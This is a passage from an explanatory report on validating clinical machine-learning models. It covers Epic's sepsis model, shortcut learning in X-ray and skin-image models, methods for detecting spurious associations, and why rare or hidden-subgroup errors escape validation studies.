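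The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk on the work, adds heart disease and explains that the 1990s team missed these patterns because the rule-learning method produced no rules about them. Another graph covered blood urea, a test of kidney function. The dataset recorded a zero if nobody had measured it, and the model gave those patients a lower risk, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well.

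Only a reader who knows enough medicine to find such patterns odd will notice them in a readable model. Such a reader can feasibly check 56 graphs. When the same researchers modelled hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs, they examined the predictions for three patients instead of trying to go through the whole model.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

In the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the inputs reflected clinicians' suspicions and the label reflected their actions. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's documents gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction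 Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the sensitivity was 33% and the PPV was 12%.

Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria from two federal agencies, whereas Epic, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, used sepsis-related treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's performance also depends on which patients a hospital treats. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000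 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The 2021 test counted predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors often act before then, so some of those predictions came too late to give them new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to plan treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. They then scored each hospitalisation by its highest prediction in each of three periods.

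| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A PPV of 5% means that patients who triggered an alert were about as likely to have sepsis as anyone else in the study. The AUC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers used blood cultures alone as the cut-off, and barely fell, to 0.61, when they used fluids. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

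The fall in AUC for Epic's model could also have occurred because predictions made earlier in a stay have less data to draw on and sepsis is harder to foresee from further away. By the time a patient met the criteria, the record held a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 22 at the first sign of treatment planning. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of Epic's loss could therefore reflect the harder task, and the rest is consistent with dependence on clinicians' behaviour.

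The scoring method may also help explain why the AUC was below 0.5. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. If the researchers took the highest score from the entire stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score.

Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that several organisations using different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Both claims could be true, because an alert that detects a doctor's suspicion can't find a patient nobody had noticed but might still get antibiotics to a suspected case faster.

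### Why the updated model's results barely changed

Wong and colleagues applied a similar restriction to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic had redesigned after criticism of the first. Their cut-off was the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, or the onset of sepsis if no order came before it. The restriction lowered the range of AUCs across the four health systems from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning time before the cut-off ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

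The new model is probably better than the first version, which Wong and colleagues also ran on the same encounters. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before the onset of sepsis, and it did worse than the new model before clinical recognition too. Local tuning may account for some of the new model's advantage.

The two studies also tested different patients. Kamran and colleagues included only hospital inpatients, whereas Wong and colleagues also included people who went home from the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter without sepsis lasted about five hours. Tuttle and colleagues point out that short stays give patients without sepsis fewer chances to set off a false alert, which inflates an AUC based on one score per stay. Emergency patients may also be easier to rank because their illnesses range from minor to grave.

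The labels also differed. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that, as they applied it, requires both a culture and antibiotics. Every sepsis case in their study was therefore one that clinicians eventually suspected and treated, and a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would count as not having it. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were live, so some may have prompted the orders that defined the label, although sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

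For these reasons, the redesign may not be the only reason the drop shrank from 0.15 to between 0.01 and 0.03. The second result does show that, for these patients and this label, the model kept most of its ability to rank encounters when predictions made after the first order were excluded.

It is less certain whether that leaves time to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases of sepsis and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the Boston study, where the untuned model ran silently, the median warning among flagged cases was two hours before onset. The patients were different, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but an alert can come before the label and still be later than clinicians would want to start treatment.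 Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert in the Boston study, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful ones.

### Testing a model before clinicians act

Yang and colleagues want this kind of test to be a condition of deployment for any model meant to help before clinicians recognise a problem. Nobody can observe when a doctor first becomes worried, so evaluators choose in advance an observable sign, known in the paper as a recognition proxy. It could be a note that mentions suspected sepsis, an order for a culture, the start of treatment or a diagnostic code. Notes come closest to the moment of suspicion, but staff write them inconsistently. Orders have clear times, though some are routine. Treatment usually starts later, and a code may appear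 days afterwards. The evaluators measure discrimination and calibration using only predictions made before the chosen sign, then repeat the analysis with other plausible signs.

This procedure can support a claim that the model forecasts an outcome before the chosen sign, but claiming that it recognises a change already under way requires more evidence. To provide it, reviewers go through each record at fixed times, seeing only what staff could have seen then, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected course. For a patient on the third day after pancreatic surgery, they might see the observations, drain fluid and blood results available by 6 a.m., but not whether a complication followed.

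In an invented case, reviewers find nothing wrong at 4 a.m. but see a clear change at 6 a.m. The model's alert fires at 7 a.m. and a doctor orders a lactate test at 10 a.m., so the alert detected the change three hours before the order. An alert at 3 a.m. would have been a forecast, and one at 5 a.m. would be impossible to classify because the change might have come before or after it. If a nurse also wrote "possible sepsis" in the notes at 6.30 a.m., and that note is taken as the time staff recognised the change, the 7 a.m. alert came half an hour after they did.

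The proposal comes from a viewpoint article that analyses no data. Expert review of records at many time points would be expensive, so the authors suggest reviewing only a sample of patients. They also acknowledge limits to the cheaper test. An uneasy nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often before anyone orders a test, so the model's inputs can reflect suspicion before the chosen sign appears. The cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain, and how common the outcome is among them. A fall in AUC, including the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, therefore does not measure how much a model depended on clinicians' judgement.

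### Uses for which suspicion is a legitimate predictor

An order for a blood culture reflects things a doctor notices at the bedside that never reach the record, such as a patient's colour or confusion. Removing orders from a model discards that information, and the remaining predictors may not be useful. The simple model that Kamran and colleagues built without orders had an AUC of only 0.51 before treatment planning began.

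Developers should keep these predictors for some purposes. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use and in need of repair only before it guides treatment. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care needs a model that still assigns low risk to patients with asthma. A hospital estimating tomorrow's demand for intensive-care beds can likewise use every culture and lactate order on its wards. Yang and colleagues accept such models for ranking patients whom clinicians already suspect of being ill, provided the hospital uses them only for that purpose.

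Developers can also report how much of a model's accuracy comes from the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* identifies the ordering of tests on clinical suspicion as a source of bias and quantifies the contribution of measurement patterns separately. A hospital can use such figures to estimate how much accuracy the model could lose if the hospital's ordering habits differ from those in the training data.

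The case for keeping these predictors is weakest when a hospital buys the model to catch patients whom staff might overlook. If nobody has noticed a patient's decline, staff may have ordered no cultures and few blood tests. A model that relies on such orders will tend to give that patient a low score, which may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have gone to check.

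## Testing for spurious associations before deployment

Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act tests whether a model relies on doctors' suspicions, but it would not expose a model that recognises the scanner. Developers and hospitals can run other tests before deployment. Most of these detect a shortcut only if someone already suspects it. A few can show that a model relies on something nobody had thought of, but they rarely identify it.

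### The argument from external validation

A model may do much worse in external validation than in the internal test because it learned an association that does not hold at the new hospital. The drop may instead occur because the patients there are harder to diagnose, or because staff record the outcome label differently, as with the looser definition of pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

If the accuracy holds up, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not rely on a shortcut. Set out in full, the argument is:

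1. A shortcut is an association in the training hospitals that does not hold at the validation hospital.
2. A model that relied on such an association would be less accurate at the validation hospital.
3. The model is about as accurate there as it was in the internal test.
4. Therefore, the model does not rely on a shortcut.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the validation confirms only that accuracy did not fall. The validation hospital may share the shortcut, since it probably also treats collapsed lungs with chest tubes and sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* about associations that run through a whole society, such as the one between occupation and gender. If the training and test data both contain the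 association, a model that relies on it scores well on both, so the association looks harmless.

Average accuracy can also hide a failure. Suppose model A is right about 90% of patients at the hospital where its developers trained it, and model B is right about 85%. At a new hospital, A is right about 80% of one group of 600 patients and 95% of the other 400, while B is right about 84% and 80%. A gets 860 of the 1,000 patients right and B gets 824, so A looks better at both hospitals, even though B is more accurate for the group of 600.

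Salaudeen, Zhang and their team searched for groups like this in real images. They trained 1,800 neural networks, with a range of designs and settings, to tell normal chest X-rays from those with an abnormal finding. The training images came from four public collections, and the 71,433 test images came from a fifth. Networks that were more accurate on the first four collections were usually more accurate on the fifth too, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then used an algorithm called OODSelect to look for a large subset of the test images in which this relation was reversed. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which networks that did better on the first four collections tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

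The researchers calculated this correlation from networks not used in the search, so they did not simply fit the subset to particular networks. The images that networks most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the subset was not just a collection of hard cases. Networks that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, OODSelect found reversed subsets containing about a quarter of the images from one hospital and 40% from the other.

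*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlation supports a weaker claim, because it does not show how much the networks differ in accuracy. For the overall relation to stay positive, as accuracy on the familiar collections rises, accuracy on the other 16,000 or so X-rays must rise more than three times as steeply as accuracy on the 55,000 falls. Differences in labelling could also contribute, since a network that had learned one collection's labelling habits would do well there and badly on images that another hospital labelled by different rules. OODSelect requires hundreds or thousands of networks to compare, so a hospital cannot run it on the single model it wants to buy.

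### Choosing the validation hospitals

An evaluator can weaken both objections by testing the model at several hospitals with different scanners, record systems, routines and patients. Suppose each hospital had a 50% chance of sharing a shortcut, independently of the others. Four hospitals would then all share it only about 6% of the time. Real hospitals are not independent, because they buy equipment from the same manufacturers and follow similar guidelines. Four similar hospitals may provide little more evidence than one, so the evaluator has to deliberately choose hospitals that differ.

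Testing at varied hospitals also makes a failure easier to detect, provided the evaluator reports each hospital's accuracy separately. Patients for whom the model fails may make up 5% of the total at one hospital and 40% at another, where they would pull down the overall accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, support a similar policy on theoretical grounds. They suggest giving priority to test data on which models that are more accurate in the original setting do not tend to be more accurate.

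It also matters whether the hospitals test the model as supplied or first tune it on their own data. Local tuning, as in the four-system test of Epic's second sepsis model, lets a model learn associations specific to each hospital along with the useful ones.

Testing a model at different hospitals can't expose a shortcut that exists in all of them. To find out whether a model relies on chest tubes, for example, an evaluator needs X-rays taken before treatment. If the shortcut varies between hospitals, the evaluator still needs some idea of what it might be to choose hospitals that differ in the right respect. Training on data from several sources doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the networks in the OODSelect study learned from four collections.

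### Holding a suspected shortcut constant

The simplest test for a suspected shortcut is to divide the test patients by the attribute in question and calculate the AUC within each group. Patients in the same group share the attribute, so it cannot help the model rank them.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 bowel tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A mutation in the BRAF gene is present in 100 of those 200 tumours and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI would predict the mutation with an AUC of 0.80 across all the tumours, but 0.5 among those with MSI and 0.5 among those without it. It would mislead doctors about every patient with only one of the two abnormalities.

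Researchers at the University of Warwick found signs of this problem in models that predict the molecular features of tumours from microscope images. According to ecancer, the researchers compared leading machine-learning methods on samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested the models only on MSI-positive tumours or only on high-grade breast cancers. Pathologists already grade tumours by how abnormal the cancer cells look, and for some features, predictions based on grade alone were about 75% accurate, compared with just over 80% for the models.

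Neither ecancer nor ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) gives the size of the drop within groups, which makes it hard to interpret. Grade reflects real features of the tumour, so any model will find it harder to tell apart tumours of the same grade. The comparison with grade is more useful to a hospital because it shows that the images added only about five percentage points to what the pathologist already knew. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues in ICT&health that a model that cannot improve on grade has merely automated a shortcut.

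A harsher test reverses the suspected association in the test data. Müller and Berens trained a network to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on X-rays selected so that 95% were either of men with an effusion or of women without one. The AUC was 0.79 both on the standard test images and on a selection in which sex and effusion were unrelated. It fell to 0.46 on a selection in which effusions occurred mostly in women. The first two tests alone would have shown that the model was mediocre, but not that it ranked patients partly by sex.

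### Auditing the data

An evaluator can also look for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026) presents a method called G-AUDIT, developed by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each attribute recorded with the data, such as age or clinic, the method estimates utility, meaning how strongly the attribute is associated with the outcome label, and detectability, meaning how well a model can infer the attribute from the image, text or table itself.

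A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the image contains some trace of it, and doing so helps only if the attribute is associated with the label. The department that took each X-ray at Mount Sinai met both conditions.

The 2025 preprint applies the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
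|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A photograph's original dimensions can indicate which camera or clinic it came from, although they have nothing to do with cancer. Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped every photograph to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still infer the original dimensions. An audit confined to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores.

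To estimate how much damage such an attribute could do, the researchers added an artificial one that was easy to detect and varied its association with the label. At the utility measured for the skin photographs, a model that relied on the artificial attribute could lose about 0.2 in AUC when the association disappeared. This is roughly a worst case, and it does not show that any real model relies on the year or the image size.

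High scores also need medical interpretation. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care records, the audit found that a missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator were both highly detectable, as expected, since both were inputs to the model. Both also reflect what clinicians have done, so whether a model should use them to predict death depends on the model's purpose. In a set of doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But a model that recognised the specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

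G-AUDIT can assess only attributes that someone has recorded. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a model that was supposed to infer people's sex from photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara. The audit would have flagged mascara only if the dataset had a column for it.

Some audits measure the images directly and do not need such a column. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each responded to a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a network could distinguish covid-19 patients from others, the dataset contained a shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. The researchers found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can only detect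 shortcuts in properties that someone has thought to test.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

*SHORTKIT-ML* looks for shortcuts by checking whether a network's internal representation of an image contains information about an attribute beyond what the diagnosis explains. Finding such information does not prove that the model uses it. Individual detection methods can also be unreliable. Of the 13 methods evaluated in the paper, three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none. On one set of real chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged patients' sex, but excluding those three left only three to five of the other ten.

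In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and test whether its errors also change. For age, they add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal representation as the diagnosis. A setting determines whether training pushes the network to keep or discard information about age. They train the network with 25 values of this setting and five random seeds for each, which produces 125 versions.

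The researchers then freeze each version of the network and train a simple age predictor on its internal representation. The smaller the predictor's error, the more strongly the network encodes age. On one chest X-ray dataset, a network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The age predictor for an effusion detector trained without any instruction about age had an error of 11.9 years, so the detector had picked up some information about age.

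Next, the researchers measure how much the sensitivity and the false-positive rate change with age. They fit a logistic curve to each and average the absolute slopes to get a value, s. Over an age difference of Δa years, performance changes by a factor of roughly

$$e^{s \cdot \Delta a}$$

so an s of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade. If versions that encode less age also have a smaller s, the network's use of age was contributing to the unequal errors. Brown and colleagues call this a shortcut when the use of age does not considerably improve accuracy. Their definition allows a diagnostic model to make some legitimate use of age.

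To check the method, the researchers removed selected patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between patients with and without an effusion. They also tested a model that diagnoses skin conditions, including acne. A negative correlation in the table means that error rates were more equal across ages in versions of the model that encoded less information about age.

| Condition and training data | Age gap | Correlation between age error and s | p-value |
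|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, gap closed | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the expected pattern. They also show that encoding age is, on its own, weak evidence of a spurious association. Among versions that encoded age about equally strongly, the disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on the balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on the biased data.

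In the acne model, errors differed by up to 53% per decade of age, patients with acne were much younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign of a shortcut. They suggest that unequal errors can have other causes, such as a condition that looks different in different groups, less reliable labels or missing data. Their negative finding is not very secure, because the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the effusion data, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05.

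The same method showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut. Versions of the model that encoded race more strongly tended to have errors that differed more between Black and White patients, with a correlation of 0.47. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the developers could have used one of them instead.

A positive result shows that a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. The test requires a recorded attribute and enough patients in each group to measure errors reliably. A hospital would find it hard to run the test on a purchased model because it involves retraining the network many times.

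### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

In a masking test, the tester covers the part of the image where the disease should appear and checks whether the model can still make the diagnosis. The tester needs to know where that part is, but does not need a list of suspected shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion. They trained networks on the complete images, on two versions that hid the lungs and on two that showed only the lungs. In each pair, one version used the exact outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangle around them.

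With a rectangle covering the lungs, the networks still had AUCs of at least 0.74 for every condition. The lowest was for pneumonia, but a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of just 0.60 for that condition. The area around the lungs therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than those three facts did.

Networks trained on complete images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. When only the area inside the exact lung outline was visible, the AUC for some conditions was close to chance. These results suggest that the networks relied on something outside the lungs, but do not show what it was. Some of it may be medically relevant, since fluid can collect just outside the lung outline and an enlarged heart affects the area between the lungs. A network may also do badly on a masked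 image because its training images had no large black areas.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle hid it. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78. These results suggest that the glaucoma networks relied mainly on the disc, as doctors do.

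The size of the optic disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but the outline of the mask can reveal the disc's size. In a further test, Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma. The AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, probably because the network used the apparent size of the disc as a shortcut. Masking the disc could not have revealed this, because the misleading cue was inside the region that doctors consider relevant. The results may also not apply to other glaucoma datasets, since networks did well without the disc in earlier work by Hemelings and colleagues, which Sourget and colleagues cite.

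An explanation map shows which parts of an image influenced a particular prediction. One common method, SHAP, divides the image into patches, hides them in different combinations and calculates how much each patch contributes to the model's output. If the map highlights a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, the tester has found a likely shortcut. If it highlights the lungs, the model may be responding to disease, or to brightness or blur in the same place. A trace left by a scanner across the whole image may not stand out on the map.

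In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could reveal a spurious association to someone who did not know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images, so they knew which networks relied on them, and then tested explanation maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of the most influential training images. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. Explanation maps are therefore better suited to checking whether a model relies on a particular suspected artefact than to ruling out unknown ones.

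Concept-based inspection examines patterns in the network's internal activity instead of individual parts of an image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, give the example of sticking plasters, which appeared mostly beside benign lesions in photographs used to train skin-cancer detectors. The tester collects some images with plasters and some without, then finds a direction h in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the difference. For any other image x, with internal activity a(x), the score

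$$s_{\text{bias}} = h^{\top} a(x)$$

is higher when the image is more likely to contain a plaster. People check the highest-scoring images, correct any mistakes and recalculate the direction. This process finds affected images without requiring anyone to look through the whole dataset, but it starts with a suspicion about plasters.

To look for unsuspected concepts, the tester can use software to group the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, or to pick out images for which the explanations of the network's predictions are unusual. Pahde and colleagues point out that a person must still inspect the patterns and decide what each one represents, and that there may be no pattern that corresponds to the artefact. A dermatologist might recognise a plaster or a ruler at once, but a slight change in colour between cameras would be much harder to spot, and the network may represent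 it together with natural variation in skin tone. If reviewers find nothing, they may just have failed to recognise what they were shown.

### Reducing reliance on a known shortcut

Once a test has identified a shortcut, developers can try to train a model that does not use it. Müller and Berens compared several methods. The simplest is rebalancing, which shows the network more examples of rare combinations, such as women with an effusion. Another, feature disentanglement, splits the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two.

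The most consistent results across the three datasets came from combining rebalancing with a penalty based on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that also captures curved relationships. For effusion, this combination raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.46 to 0.85, but rebalancing alone reached 0.84, so the penalty added little. The penalty helped more on retinal scans with an artificial filter added by the researchers, raising the AUC on the reversed test from 0.90 with rebalancing alone to 0.98. Both methods require developers to know what the shortcut is and label it in the training data.

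Checking that a correction worked also requires enough counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods of correcting shortcuts and chose the best settings by their average accuracy across groups. In all but one dataset, the rarest groups had only two examples each. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so a developer who tried 20 useless settings would expect about five to score perfectly on that group. The corrected models in the study did much worse on the final test than in validation.

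## Why rare and late errors escape validation

Validation studies usually include thousands of patients, but only a handful of some kinds of patient. A study with only two patients from a group reveals almost nothing about how well the model performs for that group. Some outcomes also appear only after the study has ended.

### Rare, late-appearing and systematic errors

A rare error affects few of the patients on whom doctors use a model. An error is late-appearing if its trigger or its harm occurs only after the test. A systematic error repeats the same fault wherever the model runs.

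A hospital may have too few cases of an error to notice it, even when the error affects many patients across all the hospitals using the model. For example, if 500 hospitals each use the same model on 4,000 patients a year, and it misreads 1 patient in 1,000 in the same way, each hospital will have about four such failures a year, scattered among many ordinary mistakes, while the 500 together will have about 2,000. A second doctor can catch some of a colleague's mistakes because different doctors tend to make different ones, but a second copy of the model would repeat the same error.

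A rare error can also become common without any change to the model. The newer Hologic scanner raised recalls by Google's mammography system, but it supplied images for only 4,692 of the 115,973 women (4%) in the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues, so the extra recalls had little effect on the overall rate. As screening services replace their old machines, the higher recall rate can come to apply to most women.

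### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers look for one serious kind of failure, such as giving a very low risk to a patient who dies the next day, and find none. If the model fails on a fraction p of patients, independently of one another, the chance that n test patients include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

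The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

A test on 3,000 patients that finds no failures cannot exclude a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20, and a model with half that rate would pass more than one time in five. If doctors use the model 2 million times, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 2,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take 300,000 patients without a failure. These calculations assume that later patients resemble the test patients and that the testers recognise every failure when it happens.

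### How an average hides a small group

For most kinds of error, the rate is never zero, and the question is whether it has risen. In another invented example, a model is wrong about 5% of patients. Its error rate then rises to 30% in a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of patients, and stays the same for everyone else. The overall rate becomes

$$0.995 \times 5\% + 0.005 \times 30\% = 5.125\%$$

An analyst who knows the old rate, p₀, wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁ (a power of 80%) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of patients needed is roughly

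$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 5.125% would require about 240,000 patients with known outcomes. Of these, 1,200 would belong to the subgroup, and the fault would have caused about 300 extra errors among them before the analyst had enough data. If the analyst also had to estimate the old rate from a second sample of equal size, each sample would need about 480,000 patients.

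If someone knew which subgroup to check, about a dozen patients from it would be enough to detect a problem, which would take a total sample of about 2,000 patients. This estimate is rough because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 13 subgroup patients, with three or more errors among them indicating a problem.

### Hidden stratification

Often nobody knows which patients to check. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, preprint 2019, conference paper 2020) describes how a single outcome label can cover several distinct kinds of case. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. If the dataset does not record these distinctions, a model can fail on one kind of case while its overall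 accuracy looks excellent, a problem the paper calls hidden stratification.

The researchers looked for it in three ways. For hip and limb X-rays, a radiologist listed the kinds of case in advance and labelled the test images accordingly. For collapsed lungs, a radiologist searched a model's mistakes for a pattern. Finally, they used software to group images by the network's internal activity and compared the groups' error rates.

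| Task | Kind of case | Result for that kind | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures | Sensitivity 90% | 98% |
| Hip fracture | Cervical fractures | Sensitivity 91% | 98% |
| Collapsed lung | With a chest tube | AUC 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without a chest tube | AUC 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | AUC 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb | Worn joints | AUC 0.76 | 0.91 |

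The collapsed-lung result confirms the earlier warning that a model could learn to detect the treatment. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases the model missed had no chest tube. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had tubes, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already being treated. The result for worn joints matters less because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected. It may also partly reflect poor labels, since the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

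All of these groups are much larger than the 0.5% in the invented example. Even subtle hip fractures made up 6% of the fractures, and the finding that the model was less sensitive to them is based on about four missed cases out of 38. In the invented example, a test on 10,000 patients would produce about 512 errors, including 15 from the affected subgroup. A radiologist who read 100 of the errors would see about three from that subgroup and could easily find nothing in common among them. A doctor who files an incident report about one strange prediction might expose the fault sooner.

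The software had mixed success. It sorted the collapsed lungs into a group with many errors, where 17% had a tube, and a group with few errors, where 84% did. On the limb X-rays, the groups barely differed in how many had hardware or worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also considered only groups of more than 100 images, so a subgroup making up 0.5% of the patients with a disease could form its own group only if the test set had more than 20,000 patients with that disease.

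*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that software for flagging unusual images finds gross outliers but is poor at detecting subtle differences in how hospitals took the image. Grouping images by a network's internal activity can also miss errors, because networks learn to discard differences that do not help the diagnosis. The grouping probably worked for chest tubes because the network relied on them. It may not work for a slight blur that obscures the disease but that the network does not represent.

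Several training methods are designed to improve a model's accuracy for the group for which it is least accurate. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these methods usually require the groups to be known or at least approximated, and that hospitals often lack the necessary records.

### The price of searching many subgroups

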